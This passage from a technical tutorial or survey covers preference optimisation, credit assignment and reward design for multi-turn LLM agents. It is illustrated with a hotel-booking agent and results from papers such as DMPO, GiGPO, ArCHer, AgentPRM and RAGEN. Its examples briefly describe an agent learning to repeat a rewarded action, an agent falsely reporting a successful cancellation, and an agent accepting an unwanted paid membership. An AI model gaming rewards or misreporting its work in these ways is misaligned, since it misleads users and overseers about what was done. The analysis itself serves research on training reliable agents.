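Action B still always gives a reward of 7, but action A now gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A's average reward is still 6, so the best policy still has log-odds of −1 for A.

The labels are very different. Suppose labelers see one result of each action and choose between them as Bradley-Terry predicts. When A pays 10, it leads by 3 and wins 95.3% of comparisons. When A pays nothing, it trails by 7 and wins only 0.1%. Overall, A wins

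$$0.6\times0.953+0.4\times0.001\approx0.572$$

or about 57%. DPO fits these labels with log-odds of $\log(0.572/0.428)$, about +0.29, so it prefers the worse action. Choosing at random would earn 6.50 on average and the best policy earns 6.73, but the DPO policy earns only 6.43. Training has made the agent worse than its starting point, although the labelers made no errors beyond those that Bradley-Terry assumes.

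The leftover term accounts for the whole discrepancy. Under the best policy, the starting value is 6.62, and the rewards break down as follows:

| Result | Log-ratio of the action | Starting value | Luck | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 10 | −0.62 | 6.62 | +4 | 10 |
| A pays nothing | −0.62 | 6.62 | −6 | 0 |
| B pays 7 | +0.38 | 6.62 | 0 | 7 |

A's luck averages zero, because 0.6 × 4 equals 0.4 × 6. Its effect on the labels doesn't average to zero, because the logistic function flattens at both ends. When A trails by 3, it already loses about 95% of comparisons, so trailing by 7 can raise that share by only a few percentage points.

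This flattening is dangerous if the bad outcome is a disaster. Suppose A's bad result is −1,000 instead of zero. A's average reward drops from 6 to −394, but A still wins about 57% of comparisons, so DPO gives it the same log-odds of about +0.29. In the hotel task, an agent could learn a shortcut that usually saves a little time but sometimes cancels both bookings.

RLHF with a separate reward model can avoid the mistake if the reward model takes the result as input as well as the action. It can learn from the same comparisons that a payment of 10 is worth 3 more than B's payment and that no payment is worth 7 less. Reinforcement learning then tries both actions many times and averages the scores, and B has the higher average. A reward model given only the action has the same problem as DPO, because it has to give both of A's results the same score. The mistake therefore comes more from fitting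 actions directly to comparisons of their results than from using preferences.

### Comparing averages, or correcting for luck

One remedy is to let each comparison cover several results. If labelers compare A's average payment over a number of attempts with B's 7, the labels get closer to the truth:

| Attempts averaged | Comparisons A wins | Log-odds that DPO fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | +0.29 |
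| 2 | 40% | −0.40 |
| 10 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 100 | 28% | −0.95 |
| Exact average | 27% | −1.00 |

Two attempts are enough to reverse the preference in this example, though getting close to the best policy takes many more. In the −1,000 version, there is still a 36% chance that neither of the two attempts ends in the disaster.

Developers can also compare actions taken from the same state. Because both attempts share a history, this removes the effect of luck in earlier turns, but luck after the action still affects the result. A and B above already start from the same state, so sharing a state isn't enough unless the label reflects the average result. Xiong and colleagues describe maths projects that do both, branching from a partial solution and estimating the value of each next step from search or repeated completions. Agents can't always branch like this. Oh and colleagues point to actions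 such as sending an email or deleting a file, which can't be undone.

Another remedy keeps single results but corrects for luck. Xiong and colleagues propose training a network to estimate $V^*$ and adding the estimated luck to the comparison as a margin. In the example, the best policy's log-odds are −1. When A yields 10, adding its good luck of 4 gives 3, the true lead. When A yields nothing, adding its bad luck of −6 gives −7, the true gap. The labels then fit the best policy exactly. But DPO's main attraction was that it needed no value model, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this version is less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning. They leave it for future work.

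A designer can also choose winning comparisons as the goal. The original DPO paper mentions earlier theory that replaces the best policy with a "von Neumann winner", a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other. By that standard, always choosing A is correct, because A beats B 57% of the time. That standard may suit a game in which only the number of wins counts, but it suits purchases and bank transfers badly because the size of a loss matters there.

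### Preference methods for many turns

Most work on multi-turn preferences changes the loss or the objective, and each method makes different assumptions about the environment.

Xiong and colleagues keep the standard objective and restrict the task. Their models solve maths problems by writing code, running it and reading the output. Running the same code normally gives the same output, so the leftover term is zero and DPO needs little more than a mask over the tokens of the code's output. The model generates new pairs during training, and a check of the final answer labels them. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 77.5% to 83.9%, and a newer 9-billion-parameter one from 84.1% to 86.3%. On MATH, the smaller model gained about five points, reaching 51.2%, and the larger one gained 3.5 points, reaching 54.5%. These gains are useful, but luck hardly matters in this setting.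 Xiong and colleagues state that the loss is biased for conversations with a person or another language model, whose replies are random.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) change the objective in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. Their method, DMPO, penalises the policy for visiting different state-action pairs from the reference policy, instead of for choosing different actions within each state. The whole task then has one normalising constant, while the standard objective has one per state. Longer trajectories still contain more copies of the constant, so DMPO divides each trajectory's reward by its discounted length to make the constants cancel.

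The resulting loss resembles DPO with smaller weights on later turns. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten turns, the first turn has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. This can help when failed trajectories end in long stretches of repetition, which give little information about what went wrong. In one test, DPO's performance dropped quickly as the failed trajectories got longer, while DMPO's was less affected.

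The team tested DMPO on simulated shopping (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld), all through text. With noisy failed trajectories, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, usually by a small margin. On WebShop, for example, a Llama model's average reward was 0.666 with DMPO and 0.641 with DPO. On familiar household tasks, the same model did worse with DMPO, at 0.433 compared with 0.474. With cleaner data, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar science tasks, compared with 0.685 for ETO, which applies ordinary DPO to whole trajectories. On WebShop, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.701 and 0.698.

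DMPO doesn't solve the gambling problem. It always gives the first turn a weight of 1, so for the choice between A and B it reduces to DPO and again gives A log-odds of +0.29. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in general no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in changing multi-turn environments, and they call theirs a good approximation. DMPO's gains probably come from handling length and noisy data better.

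*SDPO* (2025), which trains social agents on segments of conversations, argues that DMPO's derivation misapplies the Bradley-Terry model and never justifies dividing by length. Dividing by length assumes that labelers compare average reward per turn, but someone judging a finished task may care about the total. *SDPO* also says that ETO extended DPO to whole sessions without a rigorous proof.

Xiong and colleagues describe *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani and colleagues, 2024) as a method for multi-turn chat with general preferences. It updates the policy by mirror descent, which takes a series of limited steps, each from the latest policy. General preferences need not come from a hidden score, so people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method therefore doesn't rely on Bradley-Terry, but an objective based on winning comparisons could still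 favour the gamble.

*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work in a terminal, pairing a higher-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one from the same environment. Automatic checks produce the scores. If a program labels A and B in this way, always preferring the higher payment, A wins 60% of pairs and DPO's log-odds rise to +0.41. Developers who already have numerical scores can avoid this by averaging them before making pairs, or by using them directly as rewards. In a terminal with fixed files and reliable checks, scores may depend little on luck.

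### Scoring steps with a trained policy

The log-ratio is still useful under random replies, provided that the policy came from reinforcement learning that averaged over them. Oh and colleagues prove that for the best policy under the KL-regularised objective,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

even when transitions are random. The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, with the KL penalty included in the values. This is the token-level formula from earlier, before anyone assumes that the next state is certain. In the example, it gives A −0.62 and B +0.38, the correct order, and A's score is the same whether the gamble pays or not.

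Oh and colleagues call this the "progress advantage" and use it to score agents' steps without training a reward model. They compare the probabilities that a post-trained model and its base version assign to each token in a trajectory, then combine the results into scores for steps or whole trajectories.

In the first set of tests, an agent made eight attempts at each task and the method picked one. The benchmarks were BFCLv4 (multi-turn tool calls), WebShop, AgentDojo (tasks such as email and banking) and the airline part of τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

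| Choice of attempt | Gemma4-4B average | Qwen3.5-9B average | Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop | Qwen3.5-9B on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 33.1 | 54.7 | 26.4 | 89.0 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained process reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 | 33.0 | 88.7 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 | 42.0 | 91.8 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 | 49.0 | 94.8 |

Most of the improvement came from WebShop and the airline tasks. Compared with a single attempt without random sampling, progress advantage only did as well on BFCLv4 and did worse on AgentDojo. In a separate WebShop test with a Qwen2.5 model, it solved 35% of tasks, and it solved 38% after the team also trained the policy on WebShop with GRPO.

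The second set of tests used AUROC to measure how well the score separated successful trajectories from failed ones. AUROC is the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four models, progress advantage reached 0.78 on airline tasks, against 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. On retail tasks, the judge did better, at 0.82 against 0.67. Gemma4-4B also scored trajectories written by two Qwen models, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. A third test, finding the step where a team of agents went wrong, was hard for every method.

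These headline figures are biased upward because the team chose the best of 25 ways to combine token scores for each setting. With one fixed choice per application, progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods at picking attempts and second, behind Sonnet, at predicting success. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.44 to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B.

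The theory also requires a policy close to the optimum, which is difficult to check for released models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO with the best reward possible at each KL divergence on safety and summarisation tasks, and both fell well short. Oh and colleagues argue that their own result extends to algorithms that use clipping without a KL penalty. Their proof assumes that clipping keeps the policy close to the reference, but PPO's clip limits the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch, so the policy can move much further from the reference over many batches.

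A controlled experiment on two puzzle games shows how the choice of reference and luck affect the results. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and picked one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where moves are predictable, using the true reference led to a successful pick every time, while substituting the base model gave only 4.1 points more than random choice. In FrozenLake, where a move works as intended 80% of the time, every reference helped by a similar amount, but the results remained far below a perfect choice. This makes sense because the score depends on the agent's moves, not on where it slid on the ice. The score is therefore better suited to judging decisions than to finding the attempt that succeeded.

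### Can people judge whole trajectories?

Preference training for agents also depends on whether people can compare trajectories reliably. InstructGPT's labelers compared single responses, so their agreement rate can't be assumed to hold for trajectories with dozens of clicks, some of whose effects never appear on the screen.

The multi-turn experiments above provide little direct evidence, because their labels mostly don't come from people comparing trajectories. Xiong and colleagues check final answers, Shi and colleagues treat expert demonstrations as the winners, and *LiteCoder-Terminal* uses programs. Oh and colleagues call human labels for each step of an agent's work prohibitively expensive, but that claim doesn't address accuracy. In their experiments, Sonnet judged retail tasks well but did much worse on airline tasks, where success often depends on applying company rules over a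 long negotiation. This suggests that judgement can be difficult even with the full record, though people might do better or worse than Sonnet.

Accidental labeling errors would do less harm than a consistent bias. In the version where A always pays 6, if labelers choose the wrong action by accident in 20% of comparisons, A's share of wins rises from 27% to 36%, and the log-odds that DPO fits move from −1 to −0.57. The log-odds still favor B, but less strongly. Judging a gamble by its result is a consistent bias, and it reversed the preference even when labelers were careful.

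Labelers could instead judge whether each decision was sensible given what the agent knew at the time. This would help with the gamble only if they knew the odds. In the hotel task, they would need to know how often the shortcut cancels the wrong booking, and they can't learn that from a single trajectory.

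## Assigning credit across many actions

An attempt at a long task usually ends with one score, although it may contain dozens of actions. Credit assignment means working out which of those actions caused the success or failure. In principle, the credit due to an action is its advantage:

$$A(h_t,a_t)=Q(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t)$$

Here $V(h_t)$ is the average final reward from the history $h_t$ onward, and $Q(h_t,a_t)$ is the average once the agent has taken action $a_t$. Suppose an agent looking at its list of hotel bookings goes on to succeed 60% of the time. If clicking "Cancel" next to Porto raises that to 90%, the click gets a credit of +0.3. If clicking the one next to Lisbon instead lowers it to 5%, that click gets −0.55.

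Reward design differs from credit assignment because it decides which results earn a reward. A developer who gives the agent an extra 0.2 reward for opening the bookings list has changed the goal, and the agent may learn to open the list over and over. Credit assignment keeps the goal and changes only how fast training reaches it. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Chenchen Zhang points out that some methods make this distinction less clear by replacing the final reward with many small ones. Whether this changes the goal depends on how the small rewards add up. SPA-RL, one of the methods in the survey, trains a small network to estimate progress between 0 and 1, and credits each step with the change in the estimate. Over a whole attempt, these changes sum to the final reward minus the starting estimate, so opening the list twice adds nothing to the total.

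### The same credit for every action

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If four attempts at the hotel task earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the failed one about −1.73. In the failed attempt, the agent opened the bookings list, read the cancellation terms, and then clicked "Cancel" next to Lisbon. Every token in all three actions gets −1.73, though only the last action was a mistake.

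Uniform credit does less damage than it seems to. If all four attempts began by opening the list, that action gets +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, which adds up to zero. The damage is to sensible actions that happened to occur only in the failed attempt. If only that attempt read the cancellation terms, the update makes this precaution less likely, and nothing in the group offsets it. Like the effects of luck, such errors average out over many groups, so uniform credit mainly adds noise.

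### How length removes the signal

On long tasks, every attempt in a group may fail, and better credit assignment can't always fix this. Suppose an agent gets each turn right 95% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. It then completes a 50-turn task with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is $(1-0.077)^8$, or about 53%, and GRPO makes no update from such a group.

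The table applies the same arithmetic to the typical task lengths in Zhang's survey:

| Tasks | Turns | Tokens | Attempts that succeed | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 77–36% | 0–3% |
| Realistic websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 60–21% | 0–14% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench) | 20–100 | 100,000–500,000 | 36–0.6% | 3–95% |
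| Desktop computer use (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 8–0.6% | 53–95% |

By comparison, a school-level word problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens. The percentages are pessimistic because real agents can often recover from a mistake, for instance with the browser's back button. They are also very sensitive to how reliable the agent is on each turn, which is why a little imitation learning before reinforcement learning can make such a difference. An agent that gets 99% of turns right succeeds on 61% of 50-turn tasks.

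If every attempt in a group earns zero reward, a method that only compares attempts with each other gets no learning signal, however finely it divides the credit. A method that uses a value model can still get one. If the model predicts a 30% chance of success at turn 10 and 5% at turn 11, the method can penalize the action in between.

### When the record can't settle the credit

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published up to the end of July 2026 and examines 42 of them in detail. It lists six ways in which tasks can break the assumptions behind credit assignment for maths answers, and counts how many of the 42 methods explicitly respond to each:

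| Break | In the hotel task | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weak local checks | No program can tell whether opening the help page was a good move | 32 |
| The text doesn't fix what happens next | The same clicks can lead to a different page | 24 |
| Mixed kinds of action | A click, a search and a message to the user are hard to compare | 20 |
| Limited replay | The agent can't return to the moment before it cancelled | 19 |
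| Hidden state | The database never appears on the screen | 10 |
| Several agents | One agent's message changes what another does | 7 |

The counts reflect how much researchers have worked on each problem, not how common it is. Two researchers coded the papers independently and agreed on 88.5% of the judgements. They agreed least on weak local checks and hidden state. Even allowing for this disagreement, hidden state looks neglected, since 27 of the 42 papers deal with agents.

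Zhang proves that a text record may not show whether an action helped or hurt, again because of hidden state. Suppose half the bookings on a travel site come directly from customers and half through a partner company. Both kinds show the same page, with a "Cancel" button and a "Request cancellation" button. A developer has recordings of the site's staff, who could see the type of booking on a separate screen that the recordings leave out. The staff always clicked "Cancel" for direct bookings and "Request cancellation" for partner bookings, and they always succeeded.

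Two different websites could have produced these recordings:

| Booking | Staff's click | Result | The other button on website 1 | The other button on website 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Cancel" | Success | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
| Partner | "Request" | Success | Would have succeeded | Would have failed |

On website 1, "Cancel" works for every booking and "Request" for only half, so choosing "Cancel" over "Request" is worth +0.5. On website 2, the same choice is worth −0.5. The two websites produce identical recordings, so no method can distinguish between them, even with a million recordings.

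In an experiment, an agent that can't see the type of booking and clicks "Cancel" on a random selection succeeds every time on website 1 and half the time on website 2. Zhang proves more generally that if a developer restores the same state, tries both actions, and lets the agent continue in the same way after each, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of how much more one action is worth than the other.

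This is a reason for caution about methods that assign credit by rereading finished attempts. HCAPO, for example, has a language model reread an attempt and write out how it might have gone if the agent had acted differently at each turn. This requires no extra time in the environment and may well help training, but the alternative endings are the language model's guesses, and on the travel site it would have no basis for them.

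### A value model for whole turns

PPO already has a value model, but in its usual form for language models it works token by token. An agent that takes 20 turns of 64 tokens makes 1,280 decisions by that count, and news of the final reward has to travel back through all of them. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, shorten the journey by treating each turn as one decision. Their method has two levels:

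1. The agent attempts tasks, and a memory called a replay buffer stores every turn: the history, what the agent wrote, the reward, and the new history.
2. A critic learns $Q$, the value of a complete turn. Its target is the turn's reward plus the estimated value of the history that follows, so information about the outcome moves back one turn at a time. A companion network learns $V$ by averaging $Q$ over turns that the current policy might write.
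3. The difference $Q-V$ becomes the reward for the turn, and an ordinary policy gradient trains the tokens within it. This last step needs no contact with the environment.

In the game Twenty Questions, the agent scores −1 for each question until it guesses a hidden word. Suppose the critic predicts a score of −12 from the current position and −9 if the agent asks "Is it an animal?" That question gets the difference, +3, as credit, even if the agent later plays badly and loses.

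Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on four text games and on WebShop, mostly with GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters. On Twenty Questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to pass an average score of −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The paper's claim of a hundredfold gain in efficiency comes from this one game, and −17 is a low threshold because the worst possible score is −20. On the simplest game, ArCHer only matched the best earlier method. On WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer outperformed the much larger GPT-3.5 with carefully written prompts.

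It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better credit assignment, because ArCHer reuses old experience, while PPO discards each batch after updating on it. In another game, ArCHer's learning became unstable when its replay buffer was cut to the latest 48 rollouts. There is still a theoretical argument for judging whole turns. In the worst case, a token-level critic's error in estimating advantages is larger than a turn-level critic's by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and turns of 64 tokens, that factor is 7.6.

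Another advantage of a critic in tasks with hidden state is that it is used only during training, so it can use information the agent will never have. In SWEET-RL, which Zhang reviews, the critic receives the correct answer, while the policy receives only the normal observations. For the hotel task, such a critic could use the database to check whether a cancellation had gone through.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

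GRPO became popular partly because it avoids training a critic, which is another large network. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit to individual steps without a critic by using the fact that agents often return to the same state. Eight attempts at the same shopping task, for example, will often pass through the same search page, sometimes several times in one attempt, so the method can compare how different actions from that page turn out.

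Their method, GiGPO, runs a group of attempts and computes the usual GRPO advantage for each. It then looks through all the attempts for repeated states and collects the actions taken from each one. Every action gets a discounted return, the reward that eventually followed, reduced for each turn of delay. The action's step advantage is that return minus the average for the state, with optional division by the standard deviation. The final credit is the sum of the two advantages:

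$$A=A_{\text{episode}}+\omega\,A_{\text{step}}$$

The team set the weight $\omega$ to 1 and did not tune it.

The GiGPO paper gives an example from WebShop. In one attempt, the agent reaches a page of search results and clicks the second item, which is wrong. It then goes back, clicks the first item, and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks "Next page" from the same results and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the returns are 0.9 for the first item, 0.729 for the second and 0 for "Next page". Subtracting their average of 0.543, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives step advantages of +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same credit. GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly, although the wrong item still gets a positive score because the agent recovered from the mistake.

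Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models in groups of eight attempts, with three random seeds. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
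| GiGPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

The extra calculation took about half a second in a training step of about six minutes. Removing either advantage made results clearly worse.

GiGPO depends on states repeating, and in ALFWorld more than 65% of them did. If none repeat, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. A live website with changing prices and advertisements may never show exactly the same page twice, so the designer has to decide which differences to ignore. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) defines GiGPO with a separate rule for judging whether two states mean the same thing.

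The opposite error is treating different situations as the same because they look alike. Suppose the hotel site's confirmation box says only "Are you sure?" One attempt reaches it after choosing Porto, clicks "Confirm" and succeeds. Another reaches it after choosing Lisbon, clicks "Go back", and then runs out of turns. A rule that matches situations by page alone would rate "Go back" below "Confirm", although each was right in its own situation. Matching the whole history would avoid this, but whole histories rarely repeat. GiGPO remains in use despite this problem, and *State2State* (2026) includes it to test whether a new way of preparing agents still helps when the training algorithm already assigns credit to each step.

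### Process rewards for agents

Process reward models for maths usually score steps for correctness, a standard that doesn't carry over well to agents. Clicking the wrong link may do no harm if the agent can go back, and an agent may have to log in first even though opening the login page takes it away from the page it needs. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each action on its promise, the chance of eventual success after it, and on its progress, the change in that chance since the previous action.

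Estimating an action's promise from repeated completions, as researchers do for maths, is slow when the agent has to use a real browser or database. Xi and colleagues instead use temporal differences to compute labels from attempts the agent has already made. The model first predicts the chance of success after each action. The last action's label is the actual outcome. Each earlier label is the prediction for the previous action plus the later changes in prediction, with distant changes counting for less. If the predictions in a successful attempt are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 and the outcome is 1, the changes are +0.3, −0.4 and +0.7, and the final success raises the labels of the earlier actions. Training then penalises errors both in the predictions and in the differences between neighbouring predictions.

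The team used the model to guide a search. At each turn, the search keeps the most promising partial attempts and tries several next actions from each. These are the success rates for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the search keeps eight attempts and tries eight actions from each:

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI (a grid world) | TextCraft (a crafting game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
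| Search guided by predicted outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search guided by promise | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search guided by promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Progress helps a lot on two of the tasks and hardly at all on the third. These figures measure how well the scores guide a search while the agent is working, so they are weak evidence of how well the same scores would train a policy. The search also has to try 64 candidate actions at every turn, which is easy in a simulated shop but unacceptable in a real one.

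Luck can distort the progress score, because Xi and colleagues calculate it from neighbouring predictions by assuming that the environment responds predictably. Suppose the hotel agent clicks "Confirm" with an 80% chance of success, and the site returns an error that cuts the chance to 30%. The agent then checks its bookings, which raises it to 40%. That check deserves +0.1, but the difference between neighbouring predictions is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the score penalizes the check for the site's error. The progress advantage, which compares a trained policy with its reference, avoids this particular mistake.

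*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses the name AgentPRM for a different method, which does run tasks to the end to get its labels and then trains the policy on them. 3-billion-parameter models trained this way outperformed prompted GPT-4o on ALFWorld. Process rewards have since spread to other kinds of agents. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) develops them for data analysis and describes earlier versions for software engineering and the web, the latter based on checklists of subgoals.

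### When uniform credit is enough

The experiments that favour finer credit also show that an agent can improve a lot without it. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GRPO raised the larger model's score on ALFWorld from 14.8% to 77.6%, and GiGPO, which assigns finer credit, added another 13 points.

The best-known success with uniform credit on websites is by Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*. Their reward is 1 if a set of rules finds that the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and each attempt gets a single GRPO advantage. They trained on 647 tasks and tested on 165 others, spread over five kinds of website:

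| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

The larger model ended ahead of OpenAI's o3, which solved 39.4% of tasks with prompting alone. It also beat WebRL, an earlier method with a learned reward model, by 2.4 points, or about four tasks. The smaller model fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum tasks, though with so few tasks per site this could be chance.

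Several conditions favoured this result. The agent read web pages as text, the rules for success were clear, and the team could run many copies of the sites at once. Most importantly, the model imitated 9,460 recorded attempts before reinforcement learning began. If all tasks were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would fail 49% of the time at the 8B model's original success rate, but only 16% of the time after imitation. Golubev and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, whose tasks were much longer, also learned by imitation first, and reinforcement learning with uniform credit then nearly doubled its success rate. The success rate at the start of reinforcement learning may therefore matter more than the number of turns.

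*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) reports much weaker results for uniform credit. The paper compares algorithms on TextWorld, a text adventure in which the agent explores rooms and handles objects. PPO uses a token-level critic, while GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, give each attempt a single advantage.

| Task and model | Before training | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
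|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step quest, 1.5B | 15% | 88% | 51% | 18% |
| Eight-step quest, 1.5B | 1% | 59% | 0% | 2% |
| Four-step quest, 7B | 65% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Eight-step quest, 7B | 28% | 72% | 47% | 36% |

The critic helps most where successes are rare, as the calculation about groups without a success suggests. But GRPO's failure on the four-step quest is strange, because the model already succeeded 15% of the time, and GRPO raised the same model's success rate on ALFWorld from 4% to 73% in the GiGPO experiments. Differences in training set-up probably explain part of the gap. Zhang declines to rank methods across papers for this reason, and notes that only 10 of the 42 papers repeated their training runs.

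On real software tasks, Wang and Ammanabrolu kept GRPO and changed the reward. An 8-billion-parameter model that started at 4% reached only 4.2% when the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, it reached 22%. They describe the second reward as dense, but it is still one number for the whole attempt, and every token gets the same credit. However, eight failed attempts can now earn different scores, so the group produces an update. The comparison somewhat favors the second reward because the guide measures performance on these tasks by the share of tests passed. The comparison also used only 25 test tasks.

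Rewards during the task gave mixed results. On another set of TextWorld games, the model solved 29% before training. After training with PPO, it solved 41% with a reward about every ten steps, 29% with one about every three, and 58% with one almost every step, so the middle setting brought no improvement. Demonstrations helped more reliably. On the four-step quest, 60 demonstrations followed by 400 practice attempts gave 85% success, close to the 88% from 5,000 attempts without demonstrations. Their source mattered, though, because training on TextWorld collapsed when it started from demonstrations of ALFWorld.

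A developer with a fixed budget can run more attempts with crude credit assignment, or fewer attempts with better credit assignment. Zhang found no paper that compares the two systematically, and guesses that better credit assignment becomes worthwhile as tasks get longer. That seems right for tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds. If the agent almost never succeeds, the budget is better spent on demonstrations, easier tasks or partial rewards.

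### Training that collapses

An agent's performance can also improve during multi-turn training and then collapse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied this with small Qwen models on four tasks, allowing at most five turns per attempt: a choice between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the slippery grid FrozenLake, and WebShop. The collapse occurred on the first three tasks. Early in training the models reasoned in varied ways, but by the end they repeated the same phrases whatever the situation. The team calls this the "Echo Trap".

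With PPO on FrozenLake, an early sign of the collapse was a sharp fall at step 40 in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. Average performance was still near its best then and didn't collapse until step 90. Sudden jumps in gradient size came last, and recovery was unlikely after them. Performance on WebShop didn't collapse, perhaps because the model started with a high score there.

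Uniform credit can't fully explain the Echo Trap, which Zhang presents as a result of credit too noisy to separate useful actions from repetition. Training also collapsed on the choice between gambles, which takes a single turn and so has no other turns to confuse it with. PPO collapsed too, even though its critic gives each token its own credit. It lasted longer than GRPO on the gambles and Sokoban but was less stable on FrozenLake, where random slips make the value of a position hard to estimate.

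GRPO's formula may contribute in another way. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so as attempts become more alike, trivial differences can cause large updates. Suppose 16 attempts all succeed, but one loses 0.1 for bad formatting. That attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it alone had failed.

*RAGEN* remedies this by training only on the tasks where results vary most, by default the top quarter. The stabilised version also adds a critic, removes the KL penalty and widens the clipping range as DAPO does. Filtering the tasks helped PPO more than GRPO. With PPO on FrozenLake, dropping the quarter of tasks with the least varied results extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and dropping half prevented collapse for the length of the experiment.

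Stable training did not preserve the models' reasoning. On Sokoban, the text a model wrote before acting shrank from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 training steps, and models trained without any such text often did as well. Wang and colleagues suspect that a reward for the final result can't distinguish a good plan from lucky trial and error. They found attempts that earned high rewards even though the reasoning didn't match the board.

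Several later methods in Zhang's survey change the unit of the update. PPO limits how far each token's probability can move, but small changes compound over a turn. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole turn becomes 2.7 times as likely, even though no single token comes near the limit. Turn-PPO computes both the advantage and the probability ratio for complete turns, and was more stable than ordinary PPO on WebShop and Sokoban. SORL does something similar for training on older data, and adjusts its updates when clipping becomes frequent. CARL updates only the actions about which the policy was most uncertain, and matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. Uncertainty is a rough guide to importance, however, because CARL is least likely to update confident actions, even when one is the decisive mistake, such as clicking "Cancel" next to the wrong booking.

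## Rewards that come from the state of the environment

All credit assignment methods start from a reward, and they cannot correct a wrong one. If a checker passes an attempt that cancelled the wrong booking, better credit assignment only helps the agent learn faster which click earned the undeserved reward. Agents have an advantage here over models that only write text, because agents' actions change files, forms and databases, and a program can inspect the result.

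### Four sources of reward

An agent's reward can come from four sources. Two of them, the preference model of RLHF and the answer check of RLVR, are also used for static generation. For an agent, the answer check is applied to the final message. The third source is a state check, which inspects the environment after the agent has finished, for example by looking up a booking in the database. The fourth is a trajectory judge, a language model that takes the instruction and the record of the attempt, usually with screenshots, and judges whether the agent succeeded.

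Two attempts to cancel the user's Porto booking and keep the Lisbon one might go wrong in different ways. In one, the site returns an error and cancels nothing, but the agent reports success. In the other, the agent cancels the right booking but also accepts the site's offer of a paid membership.

| Source of reward | What it reads | False report of success | Unwanted membership |
|---|---|---|---|
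| Preference model | Usually the conversation with the user | Probably accepts | Probably accepts |
| Answer check | The final message | Accepts | Accepts |
| State check | The two bookings in the database | Rejects | Accepts |
| Trajectory judge | The instruction, actions and screenshots | Rejects if it notices the error | Rejects if it notices the purchase |

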